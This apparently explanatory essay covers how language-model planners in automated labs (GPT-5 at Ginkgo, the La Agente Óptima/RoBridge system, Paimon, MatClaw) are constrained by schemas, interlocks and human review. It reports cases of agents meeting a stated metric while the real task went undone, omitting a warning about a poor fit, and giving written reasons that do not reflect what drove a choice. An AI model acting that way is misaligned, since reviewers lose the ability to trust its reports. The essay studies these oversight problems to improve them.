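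The remaining uncertainty comes from drawing the model's answer at random. Users of some models can set a seed or always take the most probable next piece of text, but providers of hosted models generally don't promise identical answers even then. A laboratory that runs a model on its own computers could probably get exact repeats. It could then replay the campaign, as it could with a Bayesian optimizer, and confirm that nobody had altered the record.

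An exact repeat would still include the platinum mistake, and it could also give a false sense of certainty. With the files supplied, 14 of 20 restarts included SDS, the most useful additive, in the opening batch. A laboratory that fixed the seed would get the same opening batch every time and might never learn that a different seed would have left SDS out.

Letting the answers vary and asking for the next batch several times before running any of them therefore gives a more informative forecast. Twenty requests would take roughly two hours at the Liverpool model's pace of about ten batches an hour. Ingredients that appear in every answer are safe to order.

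Repeated requests to the model are less reliable for predicting rare proposals. If the model would include a certain mixture in one batch out of ten, there is a 12% chance that 20 requests would all miss it (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Over a campaign of ten batches, the chance that the mixture appears at least once is 65%, if the odds stay the same throughout. No number of restarts can assure a chemist that the robot will never mix the acid with the base. A chemist who needs to be sure has to put that rule in the parameter space and use software that enforces it.

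## Automatic checks between the plan and the robot

A laboratory can write a rule such as "never mix the acid with the base" in the prompt, but the model may overlook it, as GPT-4o did with the AutoLabs rule about diluted stock solutions. The laboratory can also put the rule in software that rejects any plan that breaks it.

A schema is a fixed format that a proposed experiment must satisfy before it runs. The model can write its notes in any form, but it must enter the experiment in this format. Ordinary code then checks the entries. If one breaks a rule, the code returns an error message and nothing reaches the robot.

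### One entry on an invented plate

Suppose a laboratory makes protein in a plastic plate with 384 small wells, arranged in 16 rows and 24 columns. Each well holds 20 microlitres. The robot adds the same 9 microlitres of buffer, DNA and cell extract to every experimental well, which leaves 11 microlitres (11,000 nanolitres) for the model to fill. The model proposes this mixture:

| Field | Entry | Rule |
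|---|---|---|
| Sample number | 12 | Required, and used only once |
| Sample type | Experimental | Either "experimental" or "control" |
| Replicates | 4 | Exactly 4 |
| Potassium glutamate | 3,000 nL | 0 to 4,000 |
| Magnesium glutamate | 250 nL | 0 to 500 |
| HEPES buffer | 750 nL | 0 to 2,000 |
| Amino acids | 2,000 nL | 0 to 3,000 |
| Nucleotides | 1,600 nL | 0 to 2,000 |
| Ribose | 1,200 nL | 0 to 2,000 |
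| Spermidine | 100 nL | 0 to 200 |
| Water | 2,100 nL | 0 to 11,000 |
| Total | 11,000 nL | Exactly 11,000 |

The code checks that every required field is present and has the right type, so "about 3,000" fails where the form needs a number. It looks up each reagent in a list of the solutions the laboratory has, compares each volume with its range, and adds up the volumes.

Other rules apply to the whole plate. Three columns, or 48 wells, hold known amounts of the protein for calibration. The 78 mixtures, with four replicates each, take up 312 wells, and the remaining 24 are for controls. A plate with 79 mixtures fails because it leaves only 20 wells for controls.

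Suppose the model doubles the HEPES buffer to 1,500 nL but doesn't reduce the water. Each volume is still within its range, but the total is 11,750 nL, so the code rejects the entry. The model lowers the water to 1,350 nL and the entry passes. Without this check, everything else in the well would have been about 4% more dilute than planned, and probably nobody would have noticed.

The code would miss a different mistake. Suppose the model writes in its notes that the plate will show whether spermidine increases the yield, but puts 100 nL of spermidine in all 78 mixtures. Every entry passes, the robot runs normally and the readings look fine, but they can't show whether spermidine helped because there is no comparable mixture without it. The developers could require some mixtures to leave out the reagent under test, but they would first have to add a field to the form that names this reagent,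 because code can only check a plan against what is in the form or the rules.

### The GPT-5 and Ginkgo campaign

The plate layout in this example comes from a real campaign, but the entry and the reagent limits are invented. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) describes six months of experiments designed by GPT-5 and run at a Ginkgo Bioworks laboratory in Boston. Ginkgo sells laboratory automation, and all the authors work or have worked for Ginkgo or OpenAI, which funded the study.

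The campaign concerned cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. The laboratory breaks open bacteria and mixes the resulting extract, called lysate, with DNA that encodes the protein and with salts, energy sources and building blocks. The test protein was sfGFP, which is easy to measure because it glows green.

People chose the problem and the objective, which was to minimize

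cost per gram = cost of the mixture per litre / grams of protein per litre.

The benchmark was a recipe from *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (2025), for which a team led by Michael Jewett tested 1,231 formulations. The mixture cost $1,676 per litre and made about 2.4 grams of protein per litre, or $698 per gram of protein.

Ginkgo staff wrote the schema with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. It has three levels. For the reagent list, it checks that each reagent is available and its volume permitted. For each sample, it checks the number of replicates, and for each plate, the layout and controls. The public code, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, includes a sample entry with 17 reagents whose volumes add up to exactly 11,000 nanolitres.

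Staff also wrote the protocols that move plates between instruments. They kept GPT-5 out of this work so it would explore mixtures instead of debugging robot code. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the checks prevented "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but a robot cannot carry out.

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What changed |
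|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without examples or results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | It received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff had begun adding reagents it had proposed |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | It gained web access, a computer, the benchmark paper and fuller data; staff improved the DNA and lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | The approach stayed much the same |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring guide written by experts helped select the plates |

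The lowest cost per gram fell in every round. The best final recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre at $422 per gram, 40% below the benchmark.

Published figures for the size of the campaign differ. The preprint's results section gives 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, while its discussion section and OpenAI's account give more than 36,000 on 580 plates. Neither the preprint nor OpenAI's account explains the difference.

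Both pairs of figures work out at about 62 different mixtures per plate, which suggests that the larger pair reflects about 100 more plates of the same kind, perhaps failed runs or tests, rather than a different way of counting mixtures. The smaller pair is safer to use because the plates in the six rounds add up to its figure of 480. However, the mixtures add up to only 28,008, which is 1,519 short of its stated total.

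### A reagent list that grew

GPT-5 could not use a reagent missing from the list, because the schema would reject the plate. But it could suggest reagents in its notes, and by round 1 it had suggested so many that Smith and colleagues asked it to rank them. They bought the commercially available ones and added them to the list for round 2 or 3.

The parameter space therefore grew during the campaign, but only when a person changed the list. The Liverpool robot of 2020 had no comparable way to request triethanolamine. Anyone reviewing the Ginkgo campaign could compare the old and new lists to see exactly which reagents had been added.

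GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additional reagents, and several ended up in the best recipes. These included glucose, potassium phosphate and nucleoside monophosphates, which are cheaper versions of the building blocks of RNA. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale.

The ranking did not reliably predict what would help. Acetyl phosphate, an energy source, came second but appears in only one of the six best recipes, in a small amount. Potassium phosphate came 15th but appears in all six. A laboratory that bought only the top few suggestions would have missed it, at least until the model received the benchmark paper, which also uses it.

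Smith and colleagues give commercial availability as the criterion for adding a reagent. They don't describe a separate review of whether each one was worth testing. Skipping such a review makes sense when an extra reagent costs little and the laboratory can run thousands of mixtures, but adding a hazardous reagent would need a safety review.

### Credit for the lower cost

The best recipe works out at about $1,283 per litre (422 × 3.04), which is 23% less than the benchmark. It also made 27% more protein than the benchmark, and both differences lowered the cost per gram.

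Most of the saving per litre came from lysate and DNA, which GPT-5 did not choose and which made up more than 90% of the benchmark's cost. Ginkgo's standard protocol used lysate for 25% of the volume, compared with 30% in the benchmark, and a little over half as much DNA. The cost of the other reagents fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, or from about $144 to $79 per litre, which accounts for only $65 of the $393 saved per litre. But GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that made plenty of protein with less lysate and DNA, so its contribution was probably greater than $65.

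People also improved the materials. In its notes, GPT-5 criticized the variation between replicates in round 0, which exceeded 40% in some early plates. Staff then diluted three stock solutions so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and changed two others to stop solids from forming. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

After round 2, the researchers switched to a different plasmid (the ring of DNA that carries the gene) and improved the lysate. The largest jump in performance came in round 3, when GPT-5 also gained web access, data analysis tools and the benchmark paper. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

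The plasmid described in the methods is nearly the same as the benchmark's, so it probably doesn't explain the lead over the benchmark, though it may help explain the jump between rounds. The lysate could explain part of the lead. Smith and colleagues took the benchmark's yield and cost from the earlier publication, so the comparison does not show how the older recipe would have performed with Ginkgo's lysate. Testing both recipes side by side with the same lysate would have been fairer.

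*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Jewett told *Nature* the new recipe was "broadly similar" to his own. Jewett also said it was hard to know how much his team's published work had helped. But GPT-5 had suggested nucleoside monophosphates, which were central to the benchmark's low cost, before it received the paper. This is decent evidence that GPT-5 contributed useful biochemistry of its own and did more than search through a list.

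The $422 figure also comes from small tubes that staff filled by hand. Tubes let in more oxygen, and the same recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre in the robot's 384-well plates, about a tenth of its yield in tubes. Of the six best recipes, this one had the lowest cost in tubes but also the lowest yield in plates. The plates that guided the search were therefore an imperfect substitute for tubes, and no rule about reagents or volumes would have revealed this.

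### Flawed plates that passed validation

Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in two of the 480 plates, both after the robot had run them. In one, GPT-5 changed the fixed 2 microlitres of base buffer to make room for other reagents, which pushed the total above 20 microlitres. The schema had no rule against this, so staff added one.

In the other case, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. The wells received only glucose and ribose as added reagents and made no protein. A rule requiring nucleotides in every experimental well would have stopped this plate, but someone would have had to anticipate the mistake to write that rule in advance.

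Two flawed plates in 480 is an error rate of about 0.4%, which Smith and colleagues cite as evidence that hallucinations were rare. But that rate counts only errors that passed schema validation. GPT-5 had to write about twice as many plates as the laboratory needed because some failed validation, and the preprint does not report how many. The rate also includes only flaws that somebody noticed, so it would probably have missed a plate that tested spermidine without a proper comparison.

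Feasible plates can also give poor data. The solutions that formed solids in round 0 were on the approved list, and their volumes were allowed. The schema could not detect this problem, but the four replicates it required for each mixture helped people find it. Incubation was another source of variation. Most plates stayed at 30 °C for 20 hours, but some stayed for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, and others were incubated for six hours with shaking. GPT-5 did not receive the actual times until round 3.

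Smith and colleagues tried to check the quality of the designs as well as their format. For rounds 0 to 2, they used another language model, prompted to act as a principal investigator, to critique each plate and its justification. For rounds 3 and 4, they chose at random among the plates that passed the schema check. For round 5, they scored GPT-5's reasoning with the experts' guide, which rewarded thorough analysis and varied mixtures.

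The first kind of scoring had no clear benefit. Some of the best recipes came from plates with low scores, and costs also fell in the rounds without scoring. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the materials and tools also changed between rounds, but it gives little reason to think that scoring by a second model can check a plan's reasoning the way a schema checks its format.

GPT-5's conclusions need the same caution. It reported that spermidine improves yields, and in round 5 the median yield was 0.253 grams per litre with spermidine and 0.131 without. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures received spermidine and may have added it mostly to those that were already good. The recipe with the lowest cost per gram contains no spermidine. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible and say the explanations need to be tested in further experiments.

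### RoBridge and the five light settings

Ginkgo's schema was designed for one type of experiment. RoBridge, the gateway between La Agente Óptima and the flow reactor, has the more general job of making sure the equipment can carry out a request. Möller and colleagues describe it as a set of fixed safeguards that do not depend on the language model.

RoBridge reads the permitted quantities, units and limits from the reactor's software as it runs, so the checks match the current setup instead of an old copy of the manual. It rejects unrecognized names and returns a list of the valid ones. Every run must have exactly one limiting reagent with an absolute concentration, since the amounts of the other chemicals are relative to it.

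A simple range may not be enough to describe a device's settings. The flow reactor's lamp had only five, in steps of 25%. The platform's general description gave the light intensity as 0 to 100% and could not express this restriction, so RoBridge stored it as an extra rule in its configuration, where Óptima found it.

If the general range had been the only limit, an optimizer could have suggested 60% and a check based on that range would have accepted it. The extra rule meant RoBridge would have rejected 60% before the run used any chemicals, but this depended on somebody knowing about this particular lamp and recording its settings. On the contact-angle platform, nobody had given the planner the 50% limit on ethanol, and the campaign began with an impossible bound.

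RoBridge allows only one active campaign at a time, so two programs cannot send competing instructions to the same pumps. It also will not start a campaign while a technician is working on the machine. By default it permits only simulations, and staff have to change a setting before it can control real equipment.

The agent first fills in a form with the chemicals, solutions and vial positions. RoBridge checks that the positions exist, that no two vials share one, and that no vial exceeds the permitted volume. The agent may propose which solution a position holds, but a technician has to confirm it because software cannot easily tell what is in a vial.

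It also checks each chemical's CAS number, a standard identifier whose last digit can be calculated from the others. Water is 7732-18-5. Multiplying the digits before the last one by 1, 2, 3 and so on, from right to left, gives

8×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 + 3×4 + 7×5 + 7×6 = 105,

and the final 5 of this sum matches the last digit of the CAS number. If the agent swaps two digits and writes 7723-18-5, the sum is 104 and the number fails. But if it enters the correct number for ethanol when it means water, the number passes, because the calculation shows only that the number is well formed.

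Once the form passes, a window opens on the computer beside the robot. A technician logs in with a PIN, compares the proposed layout with the vials in the machine, corrects the table if necessary and confirms it under their own name. Nobody can do this remotely, and no campaign can start without it. The technician can see whether a vial is in the right place, but might not notice that a clear liquid has the wrong label.

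When a request is rejected because two entries are incompatible, the planner can also change the wrong one, since the error message may not show which is wrong. For example, the agent changed the NMR scan time instead of the scan type, picking one of the times the instrument's error message listed as acceptable. If the operator had not noticed, the new request might have passed and measured the wrong element.

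### What a schema replaces

Smith and colleagues say their schema kept GPT-5 focused on "relevant regions of biological parameter space". Adding a schema can give a laboratory that lets a language model plan freely some, but not all, of the benefits of a parameter space.

A schema with a list of reagents, a range for each and a fixed total defines a set of permitted mixtures, just as a parameter space does. A safety officer can check either one for dangerous combinations, whether a language model or an optimizer proposes the mixtures. Ginkgo's schema also covers things that the Liverpool parameter space left out, such as controls and replicates.

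A Bayesian optimizer scores all the permitted mixtures, including those with unfamiliar reagents, while a schema only accepts or rejects what a language model proposes. When GPT-5 received new reagents in round 2, it used them sparingly, even though it had asked for many of them. A language model may leave a permitted reagent almost untested by rarely proposing it, as happened to the ligand CgMe-PPh in the palladium campaigns.

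Unlike an acquisition function, a schema also does not connect each experiment to the objective. On a Ginkgo plate, GPT-5's reasoning connects each mixture to the goal of a lower cost per gram, and the schema does not check that reasoning. Ginkgo's software had the price of every reagent, so it could have rejected mixtures above a certain cost per litre. It could not have determined whether an expensive mixture was a sensible test or a waste of a well.

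Even a well-chosen objective may be narrower than what people want. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best recipes on 12 other proteins. A standard gel test showed only six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. In an interview with Buntz (2026), *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments*, Shetty said, "you get what you optimize for". A parameter space would not have solved this either, because the objective covered only sfGFP.

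How much a schema can replace therefore depends on how closely people fit it to the campaign. Ginkgo's schema comes close to a parameter space because it was built around one kind of mixture. RoBridge mostly describes a machine, so it could accept runs unrelated to the current goal. Óptima makes up for this by pairing RoBridge with a separate parameter space for each campaign. A run with 5 equivalents of TFAA might be within the pumps' limits, but the optimizer would not suggest it because the campaign's range ended at 3.5.

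Using both checks still allows experiments with little purpose. The flow reaction needs light, but the lamp's five settings included 0%, and so did the campaign's parameter space, so a run in the dark would have passed both checks. That run could be a useful control or a wasted hour, depending on why somebody wanted to run it.

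## What a human reviewer can check

A reviewer can judge whether a permitted experiment is worth running only if they can see both its settings and its purpose. The form of the specification largely determines which of these they see.

### The same campaign in two forms

Suppose a chemist wants to make an ester in higher yield. A robot runs the reaction in sealed vials, each with 1 millimole of starting acid. If a Bayesian optimizer will pick the experiments, the reviewer gets this table:

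| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Solvent | Toluene, ethyl acetate or 2-methyltetrahydrofuran |
| Temperature | 40 to 90 °C |
| Time | 10 to 120 minutes |
| Catalyst | 1% to 10% of the acid, by number of molecules |
| Constraint | At least 10 °C below the solvent's boiling point |
| Objective | Highest yield |
| Budget | 40 vials |

If a language model plans the experiments directly, the reviewer gets a written goal: "Find mild, cheap conditions that make this ester in good yield. We hope to produce it at our plant next year, and the plant cannot recycle toluene." The reviewer also gets several pages of standing instructions, a transcript, the generated program and a paragraph of reasons. The model's first plan has eight vials, all in ethyl acetate at 50 to 65 °C with 5% catalyst.

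| Question before the first run | Answer from the table | Answer from the goal and first plan |
|---|---|---|
| Could a vial of ethyl acetate reach 80 °C? | No. It boils at 77 °C, so 67 °C is the limit | Not in the first eight vials, but a later plan could include one |
| How much catalyst could the campaign use? | At most 4 millimoles (40 × 0.1) | 0.4 millimoles in the first plan, with no limit afterwards |
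| Which vials come first? | Unknown until the optimizer runs | The eight in the plan |
| What is the ester for? | No entry | Production at the plant |
| Do the solvents suit that purpose? | Impossible to tell | Yes, in the first plan |
| What yield will a leaking vial count as? | No entry | Only someone who reads the program can tell |

A safety officer would find the table more useful than the goal. A process engineer would do better with the goal, because they could see from it that testing toluene would waste vials. Someone with only the table would have no reason to object to toluene. Both reviewers would have to ask to learn about leaking vials.

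The chemist could combine the two forms by writing the goal above the parameter table and adding a line about failed runs, which would take a minute. La Agente Óptima produces something close to this combination, so its records show how review works in practice.

### Before a run: what the preview left out

Before any hardware moved, the operator of the flow reactor asked the agent for a sample request to show a colleague in the laboratory. Möller and colleagues reproduce this request, a JSON document with about 18 settings for the first experiment. A chemist can read most of it without knowing how to program, because each entry has a name, a value and often a unit. For example, the residence time is 1,800 seconds and the amount of TFAA is 2.2 equivalents.

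The preview contained only the settings the agent meant to send. The platform has at least eight more for the NMR analysis alone, and it uses its own defaults when a request omits them. The request omitted the scan type, and the wrong default contributed to the failure of the first run. The operator asked what analysis the platform would use only after the run was in the queue. The agent listed the omitted settings and pointed out that the default scan might be unsuitable for fluorine, but suggested confirming this after the first result.

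The preview also omitted a setting that determined which results counted. The platform rejected any product peak wider than 0.2 parts per million (the unit of position in an NMR spectrum). This limit later disqualified three runs, and a reviewer who saw only the preview could not have questioned it.

A more useful preview would show every setting the instrument will use, with the defaults marked. Ordinary code could produce it from the platform's description of its settings. The preview would be longer, but the reviewer could concentrate on the defaults, which nobody in the conversation chose.

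### During a run: approving the next step

Approving experiments in small steps limits the damage a mistake can do. Before the yield-only campaign on the flow reactor, the agent recommended five new measurements followed by a review.

The operator then said that the reactor was free until 8:30 the next morning. The agent estimated that 8 to 10 valid experiments would fit and suggested eight, which the operator approved. The size of the step depended on the time available as well as the chemistry. Running the reactor overnight was a sensible use of an expensive machine, but it meant that nobody planned to look at the results between the first experiment and the eighth.

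The first experiment gave the record yield of 58.8%. The second crashed during analysis and returned neither a yield nor a peak. The program stopped, as its rules required, and the agent recommended inspecting the logs before trying again. The operator instead told the agent to treat the crash as another random NMR failure and continue, which led to the runs that the technician later advised discarding.

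In this case the automatic check worked, but the operator overrode it. The operator had some reason to, because earlier NMR failures had gone away when the platform repeated the run. Reviewers often have to decide quickly whether to approve a step during a campaign, while the machine sits idle and their most recent experience favors carrying on.

### After a run: what the records can show

An auditor can compare the predictions stored by Óptima's optimization service with the measured results. Suppose the service predicted a yield of 46% with a standard deviation of 6, and the measured yield was 0%. That is more than seven standard deviations below the prediction, so it is worth investigating whether the model was badly wrong about that region of the parameter space or something went wrong in the run.

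These predictions, and the acquisition values stored with them, exist only for experiments the statistical model chose. The agent chose the six starting experiments on the flow reactor and the last one in the contact-angle campaign, so an auditor has only the agent's written reasons for those.

RoBridge keeps a separate ledger of who did what and when. Each entry includes a fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so editing or deleting an entry breaks the chain of fingerprints from that point on. An auditor can find out who requested an experiment and which technician confirmed the vials. The optimization service logs only shortened summaries of each request, and by default an operation continues even if writing to the log fails.

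Records can also show what a table of final results leaves out. The table of 23 valid experiments gives a yield of 48.5% for experiment 17 and 45.1% for experiment 19. The transcript shows that the platform had run both sets of conditions before:

| Experiment | Attempt | Yield reading | Peak width (limit 0.2) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 25.0% | 0.33 | No |
| 17 | 2 | 48.5% | 0.11 | Yes |
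| 19 | 1 | 27.0% | 0.28 | No |
| 19 | 2 | 25.7% | 0.22 | No |
| 19 | 3 | 45.1% | 0.11 | Yes |

After experiment 19 failed a second time, the agent advised against another attempt, because it might pass by chance and would be "drifting away from a robust measurement policy". The operator asked for one more, and it passed.

The accepted readings may well be correct, since a broad peak can indicate a poor measurement. But the two rejected readings for experiment 19 agree closely with each other and are far below the third. An auditor who read the transcript would probably ask the laboratory to repeat the experiment, but one who saw only the final table would accept the 45.1%.

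### How much a person could read

The flow-reactor campaign involved 69 messages from the operator and 1,108 calls to a language model, or about 16 calls per message. More than half the calls (610) came from subagents, which worked in separate conversations on tasks such as writing code.

The models produced 328,000 tokens, the pieces of text that they read and write. Kitchin (2025), in *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs*, gives a rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token, so this is about 246,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 16 hours to read it all, while the agent worked for 2 hours and 16 minutes. The reading would probably take even longer because code is slower to read than prose.

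A reviewer who read for an hour on each of the campaign's five days would get through about 30% of the text. The models also received 114.5 million input tokens, but most of those were presumably the same material sent again with each call, which nobody would need to read more than once.

Partway through, the operator chose to have the agent report only alerts, important changes, occasional confirmation that it was still running, and an analysis of each finished experiment. The operator expected this to cut the output from hundreds of lines a day to between 20 and 80, and the full logs stayed on disk. This is a reasonable way to supervise a reactor, but the program then determines what counts as important. The alerts covered failed runs and missing peaks, and would not have flagged a badly chosen weight in the objective.

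The search space, the formula for the objective, the rule for failed runs and the defaults fit on a page or two and affect every experiment, so reading them is a better use of a reviewer's time than reading a random 30% of the material. If a planner designs each batch from scratch, no such short list covers the whole campaign, and the reviewer has to review every batch.

### Errors that look like results

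Reviewers are most useful for catching errors that nothing else will reveal. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* studies such errors in Paimon, a group of language-model agents that simulate the motion of atoms. Simulations use no chemicals, but they are useful for studying planners because researchers can repeat the same request many times.

The study sorts errors by their effect. A benign error barely affects the result, a loud one produces a crash or an absurd number, and a silent one produces a plausible but wrong number. The same kind of mistake can be any of these. Suppose the user asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). With a step of 1 femtosecond, the simulation only runs more slowly. With a step of 10 it crashes, and with a step of 3 it finishes normally but the physics is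 corrupted.

In one test, an agent wrote scripts to measure how far lithium ions move through a battery electrolyte. The script has to correct for any drift of the whole liquid. The agent's basic version instead corrected for the average drift of the lithium ions, which removes part of the motion it was supposed to measure. Only 1 of 100 scripts passed. The mistake was in a single option of one command, and the simulation would have run without reporting an error. When the researchers added a second model to mark the relevant passages in the software's manual, the pass rate rose to 66%.

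The researchers also ran the full system 30 times on a complete calculation of how fast lithium moves. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had benign errors and four had silent ones. A single agent with the same tools and instructions had 12 silent errors in 30 runs and only one loud error. The researchers had not optimized the single agent, so this is weak evidence for using several agents, but it is better evidence that a run can finish normally and still need checking.

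One of Paimon's silent errors would have been benign if the system had added a one-sentence warning. The instructions required a longer simulation if a straight line fitted the data too poorly, but in four runs the system skipped the extension. In three of them it reported that the fit was inadequate, and the researchers counted those errors as benign. In the fourth it gave no warning, so the user had no reason to doubt the number.

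The researchers say that only inspecting the script can catch a silent error, but this need not mean reading every line. They had a language model check the scripts against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the time step was 1 femtosecond. Human experts independently graded 50 of the scripts and reached the same verdict on all of them. A laboratory could give its reviewers a similar list, but someone who knows the usual mistakes has to write it.

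### When the plan meets its own criteria

A script can also follow a poor plan exactly. *MatClaw* (Zhang and Yakobson, 2026) describes an agent that had to train a fast model of the forces between atoms in a ferroelectric crystal, a material whose electrical polarization can be reversed. In this crystal, the polarization reverses when copper atoms jump from one side of a layer to the other. The written instructions set a clear stopping condition, an average force error below 0.10 electronvolts per ångström on data kept out of the training.

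The agent reached 0.082 in 44 minutes and stopped. But it had generated its data from simulations lasting 1 picosecond, which is too short for any copper atom to jump. No atoms jumped in the simulations behind its test data either, so the test didn't cover the process the researchers wanted to study. According to Zhang and Yakobson, an expert would have known that the jumps need at least 10 picoseconds.

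For the second attempt, they gave the agent a paper on the method and required initial simulations of at least 20 picoseconds. The error started at 0.103, because the test now included the difficult jumps, and fell to 0.098 after two more rounds of training. This model was better than the one from the first attempt but had a higher error, so a reviewer who compared only the two final scores would have picked the wrong one.

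The second case concerned the temperature at which the crystal loses its polarization. The agent first reported 230 ± 35 K. Its data showed the copper atoms further out of position at 350 K than at 300 K, which is physically implausible and suggests that the simulations were too short to settle. Zhang and Yakobson then added one requirement, that the agent check convergence with a trial simulation near the transition. The agent then reported 261 ± 10 K and took 8 steps instead of 17.

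Zhang and Yakobson call the missing knowledge tacit, meaning that researchers pick it up from experience and rarely write it down. A reviewer with a parameter table needs this knowledge too, because a table could have explicitly listed a simulation length of 1 picosecond and still been wrong. In both cases, the problem was solved by a person who knew what to look for, and who needed one number from the plan in the first case and two from the results in the second. Finding the right reviewer may therefore matter more than giving the reviewer more to read.

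### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model's explanations may not match what it does, which matters because a reviewer who cannot read everything will be tempted to rely on them. MatClaw writes a plan, then the code, then a summary, an order Zhang and Yakobson chose deliberately. A summary written before the code would describe an intention, and the code might do something else, for instance if the agent added steps or worked around an error. A reviewer who approves only the plan likewise cannot be sure that the code will follow it.

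It is harder to tell whether an explanation gives the actual reasons for a choice. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by putting hints about the answers in multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, and the test involved choosing answers rather than experiments, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a fluent rationale explains what caused a choice.

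In the palladium campaigns, a reviewer who read GPT-5.4's remarks about the risks of the ligand CgMe-PPh might have taken them for ordinary caution about an untested compound. The comparison with the blind campaigns showed the influence of the ligand's name far more clearly than those remarks did.

A laboratory can use the same method before approving a batch. If the model's output cites a particular paper as the reason for including an additive, a reviewer can remove the paper and rerun the model several times. A single repeat proves little because the answers vary by chance. If the additive appears every time, the paper was probably not the reason. This takes computing time but no chemicals, and it can test only the causes that the reviewer thinks to vary.

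A Bayesian optimizer chooses an experiment because of its acquisition value, but a chemist cannot tell from that value whether the chemistry makes sense.

When a language model explains an optimizer's choice, the reviewer again has chemical reasoning to check, but that reasoning is less certain. For example, the agent's claim that the green score had been restricting the reagents is doubtful. The agent was more careful about the 58.8% yield, and said that one experiment could not show which change had raised it.

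### Plain words for people who do not read code

The best argument for written goals in review is that more people can understand them. A process engineer, a safety officer and a head of department can all object to a bad purpose, but few people in those jobs can read an optimizer's settings. In the ester example, the engineer's objection to toluene depends on a sentence that a standard parameter table has no field for. Such a table also has no field for the Liverpool team's reason for leaving out triethanolamine.

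Being able to ask questions also helps. When the flow reactor's operator asked what the optimizer was optimizing, the agent answered accurately. It compared two example results, which made the 80:20 weighting much easier to understand than it was from the code.

But the prose helps reviewers only with what it mentions. It lets them check the purpose of an experiment, and someone still has to check that the settings serve that purpose. In the contact-angle campaign, the operator fully understood the goal and still approved a program with the 180° rule. The preview for the flow reactor was readable but omitted the scan type. A reader of the ester goal can confirm that the chemist wants to avoid toluene, but has to read the plan or the program to find out whether the model will avoid it.

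A laboratory can also get this benefit without a language model, since a chemist can write two sentences explaining the experiment's purpose above any table of variables. People often don't, perhaps because an optimizer runs just as well without them, while a language-model planner needs a stated goal before it can start.

### What safety committees ask for

Formal safety review already requires part of the specification in advance. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health's guidelines on recombinant DNA have long required researchers to register many projects with their institution's biosafety committee. The registration gives the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequences, the host organism, the vector that carries the DNA into it, any protein the researchers intend to produce, and the containment conditions. The committee must approve higher-risk experiments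 before they begin. For chemicals, the federal laboratory standard requires employers to have a written safety plan identifying which operations need prior approval.

These rules mostly cover materials, hazards and precautions. A committee does not usually need to know which of 500 permitted mixtures the robot will make on a given day. In that respect, a registration is more like a parameter space than a protocol, because it sets outer limits and the researchers choose within them.

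Both sets of rules predate language-model planners, and neither depends on who thought of the experiment, so the investigator or employer remains responsible if a model proposes it. The practical difficulty is that a committee cannot tell from a goal such as "make this enzyme more stable", or from the planner's first batch of proposals, which organisms, genes or chemicals the planner might propose in its tenth batch.

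Möller and colleagues argue that fixed safety interlocks and explicit human authorization should continue to limit what agents can do as they gain more control over laboratories. To apply this, a committee could approve a list of materials and conditions along with the written goal, and have software reject anything outside the list. If the planner then requested a gene from a new organism, the request would go to the committee before the robot could use the gene.
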